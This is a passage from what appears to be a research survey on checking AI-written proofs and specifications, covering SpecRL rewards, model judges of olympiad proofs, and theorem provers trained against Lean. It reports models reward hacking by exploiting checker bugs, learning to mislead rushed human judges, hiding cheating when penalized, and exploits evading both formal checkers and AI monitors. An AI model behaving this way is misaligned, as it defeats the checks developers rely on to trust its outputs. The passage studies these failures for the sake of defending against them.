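The reference sets a ceiling, though, and here another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the references. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ceiling by testing whether a specification rejects wrong outputs, as a good one should. It runs the program on some inputs, records the outputs, and changes them to wrong ones for the test.

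Their example is a method that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Under Specification A, the result for a non-empty list must be at least as large as every element. Under Specification B, it must also be one of the elements. The program satisfies both specifications, so Dafny accepts both.

| Input | Wrong output | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|---|
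| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | allows it | rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | allows it | rejects it |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects it | rejects it |
| empty list | 99 | allows it | allows it |

A specification that Dafny accepts scores 0.5, plus half the share of wrong outputs it rejects. A therefore scores 0.625 and B scores 0.875. To score 1, a specification must also require that an empty list gives −1. Specifications that constrain nothing score 0, because otherwise they would score higher than a serious attempt that Dafny rejects.

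In another example, a method searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification covered only the case where the method reports a match, and it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with Yan and colleagues' kind of reward wrote a specification that improved on the reference and got full marks, although it still accepted three of the wrong outputs. The model that Huang and colleagues trained with the new reward wrote one that rejected all eight.

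Each half of this reward can fail without the other. When Huang and colleagues removed the wrong-output tests, a small model wrote weaker specifications. When they removed the reward for passing Dafny, the model rejected far more wrong outputs, but Dafny accepted its specifications less often than before reinforcement learning. Even with both halves, Dafny accepted only 10.4% of the largest model's single attempts on the main benchmark, up from about 5.4%.

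This method also treats the program's behaviour as correct. If a programmer meant to return the largest element but wrote code that returns the smallest, the best-scoring specification would require the smallest, and the proof would certify that the buggy code meets it.

### Judges who read prose

Most answers have no formal specification, so a model or a person must read them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six models judge prose proofs of olympiad problems. Other models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects.

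Averaged over three sets of instructions, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random guessing would score 50%. One set of instructions, which demanded strict step-by-step grading, made the models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's result by 27.3%.

The judges typically missed errors in one of two ways. They repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it, or they supplied a missing argument themselves and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. Naik and colleagues made use of the second tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. They combined specialized instructions like this one in a vote of twelve readings, with at least eight needed to accept a proof. On one collection of proofs, the vote raised the small Qwen model's score from 75.5% to 85.2%.

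Error rates like these may be tolerable for sorting a fixed set of proofs, but they are more serious in training. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of flawed proofs, and a model writes eight flawed proofs of a theorem it can't prove. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Training then reinforces whatever was in that proof, and there is no correct proof to reinforce instead. As the model learns which flawed proofs the judge accepts, the judge's error rate should rise above 10%. Naik and colleagues tested existing proofs, so their figures don't show how far it would rise. The attacks on learned verifiers described in the previous section give some idea of the danger.

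Models may also make errors that they can recognize. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), 24 models wrote proofs in a very simple formal language. They often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same steps in isolation. A judge shown one step at a time might therefore catch some mistakes that it overlooks in a long argument.

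People can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming tasks. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few tests people thought of.

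In 2025 other researchers examined the code behind this study and reported serious bugs that made the rewards unusually easy to exploit. After fixing one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. A model clearly has an incentive to mislead a rushed judge, but this study is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in properly built training. OpenAI's experiment with school mathematics showed that solutions can also become harder to judge when the model gains nothing by persuading anyone.

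### Provers that find a fault in the checker

Formal checkers also have faults, and training can reward a model for exploiting them. In the best-known case, a few of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs from 2025 relied on a bug that hid an unfinished step. GasStationManager (2025), in the Lean forum discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?*, points out that developers trained such provers by rewarding them whenever the proof checker accepted their output. If the checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and training will reinforce its use without any warning to the developers, because the exploit looks just like a success.

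The published proofs show that the trained model used the bug, but they don't show how often it had earned a reward that way or whether it intended to cheat. In the proof that GasStationManager examined, the unfinished step was part of an attempt to prove a true and well-known inequality. Jason Rute, who took part in the discussion, noted that nobody there had seen the model's reasoning, and that the step may have looked legitimate in that context.

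GasStationManager suggests planting false statements among the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker must be broken. Rute doubts that a model would try hard to prove something obviously false, so the planted statements would have to be plausible. Another version plants both a statement and its negation, and signals a fault if the model proves both. AlphaProof tried to prove and disprove each problem during training, so it would have exposed a fault whenever both attempts succeeded.

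If developers discard every model that falls into one of these traps and continue with the rest, they may select models that exploit the checker only where there is no trap, a weakness GasStationManager also raises. Ma and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, in which penalizing models for reasoning that revealed cheating taught them to hide it. For this reason, their audit examines only the submitted program.

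A second AI model could read each accepted proof. GasStationManager tried this with two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both spotted the unfinished step in the DeepSeek proof, but they also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 whole numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, because they couldn't follow some of its tactics. If such a reader's verdict counts towards the reward, training rewards the model for writing proofs that the reader approves. An exploit then earns a reward only if it gets past both the formal checker and the reader, so training would favour the exploits that are hardest to notice.

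Rute thinks better engineering can prevent most of this. He proposed a small, heavily inspected checker that would do much of what Comparator now does. Training could use a faster check, with periodic runs of the thorough one to look for bugs, and every published result would have to pass the thorough check. This would protect people who read the results better than it protects the model's training, because the fast check supplies the reward, and the model can learn to use an exploit regularly before anyone finds it.

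### A bet on undetected false proofs

In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification publicly bet $256 on whether such an exploit will fool experts. One wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

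The bettor who expects this to happen has a background in formal methods and computer security. Companies have strong financial reasons to train models on tasks that a program can check, and theorem proving is the best source of such tasks. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and this bettor sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. It is also unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because a model had exploited them in training. A model that learns to defeat both the kernel and the AI systems monitoring it could probably deceive many people too.

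The other bettor reviews programs that extend Lean and agrees with much of this, expecting more bugs in Lean and more models that exploit them. The two bettors disagree about whether an exploit can survive two days of expert attention. An attack on the kernel has to pass through the exported proof file, which contains only data and can't run code. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways, and a trick that passes one test will often fail another. For example, the faulty definition behind the false Collatz disproof causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source code.

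This is a good reason to expect that experts would quickly expose a short exploit. It is a weaker reason for a proof with a million lines or more, where the suspicious part may be a tiny fraction of the whole, and the second bettor also worries about such cases. Errors in the formal statement, like the one in Erdős Problem 124, are another way to lose the bet. The second bettor admits to having given little thought to misleading statements and definitions, which a second kernel would accept just as the first would.
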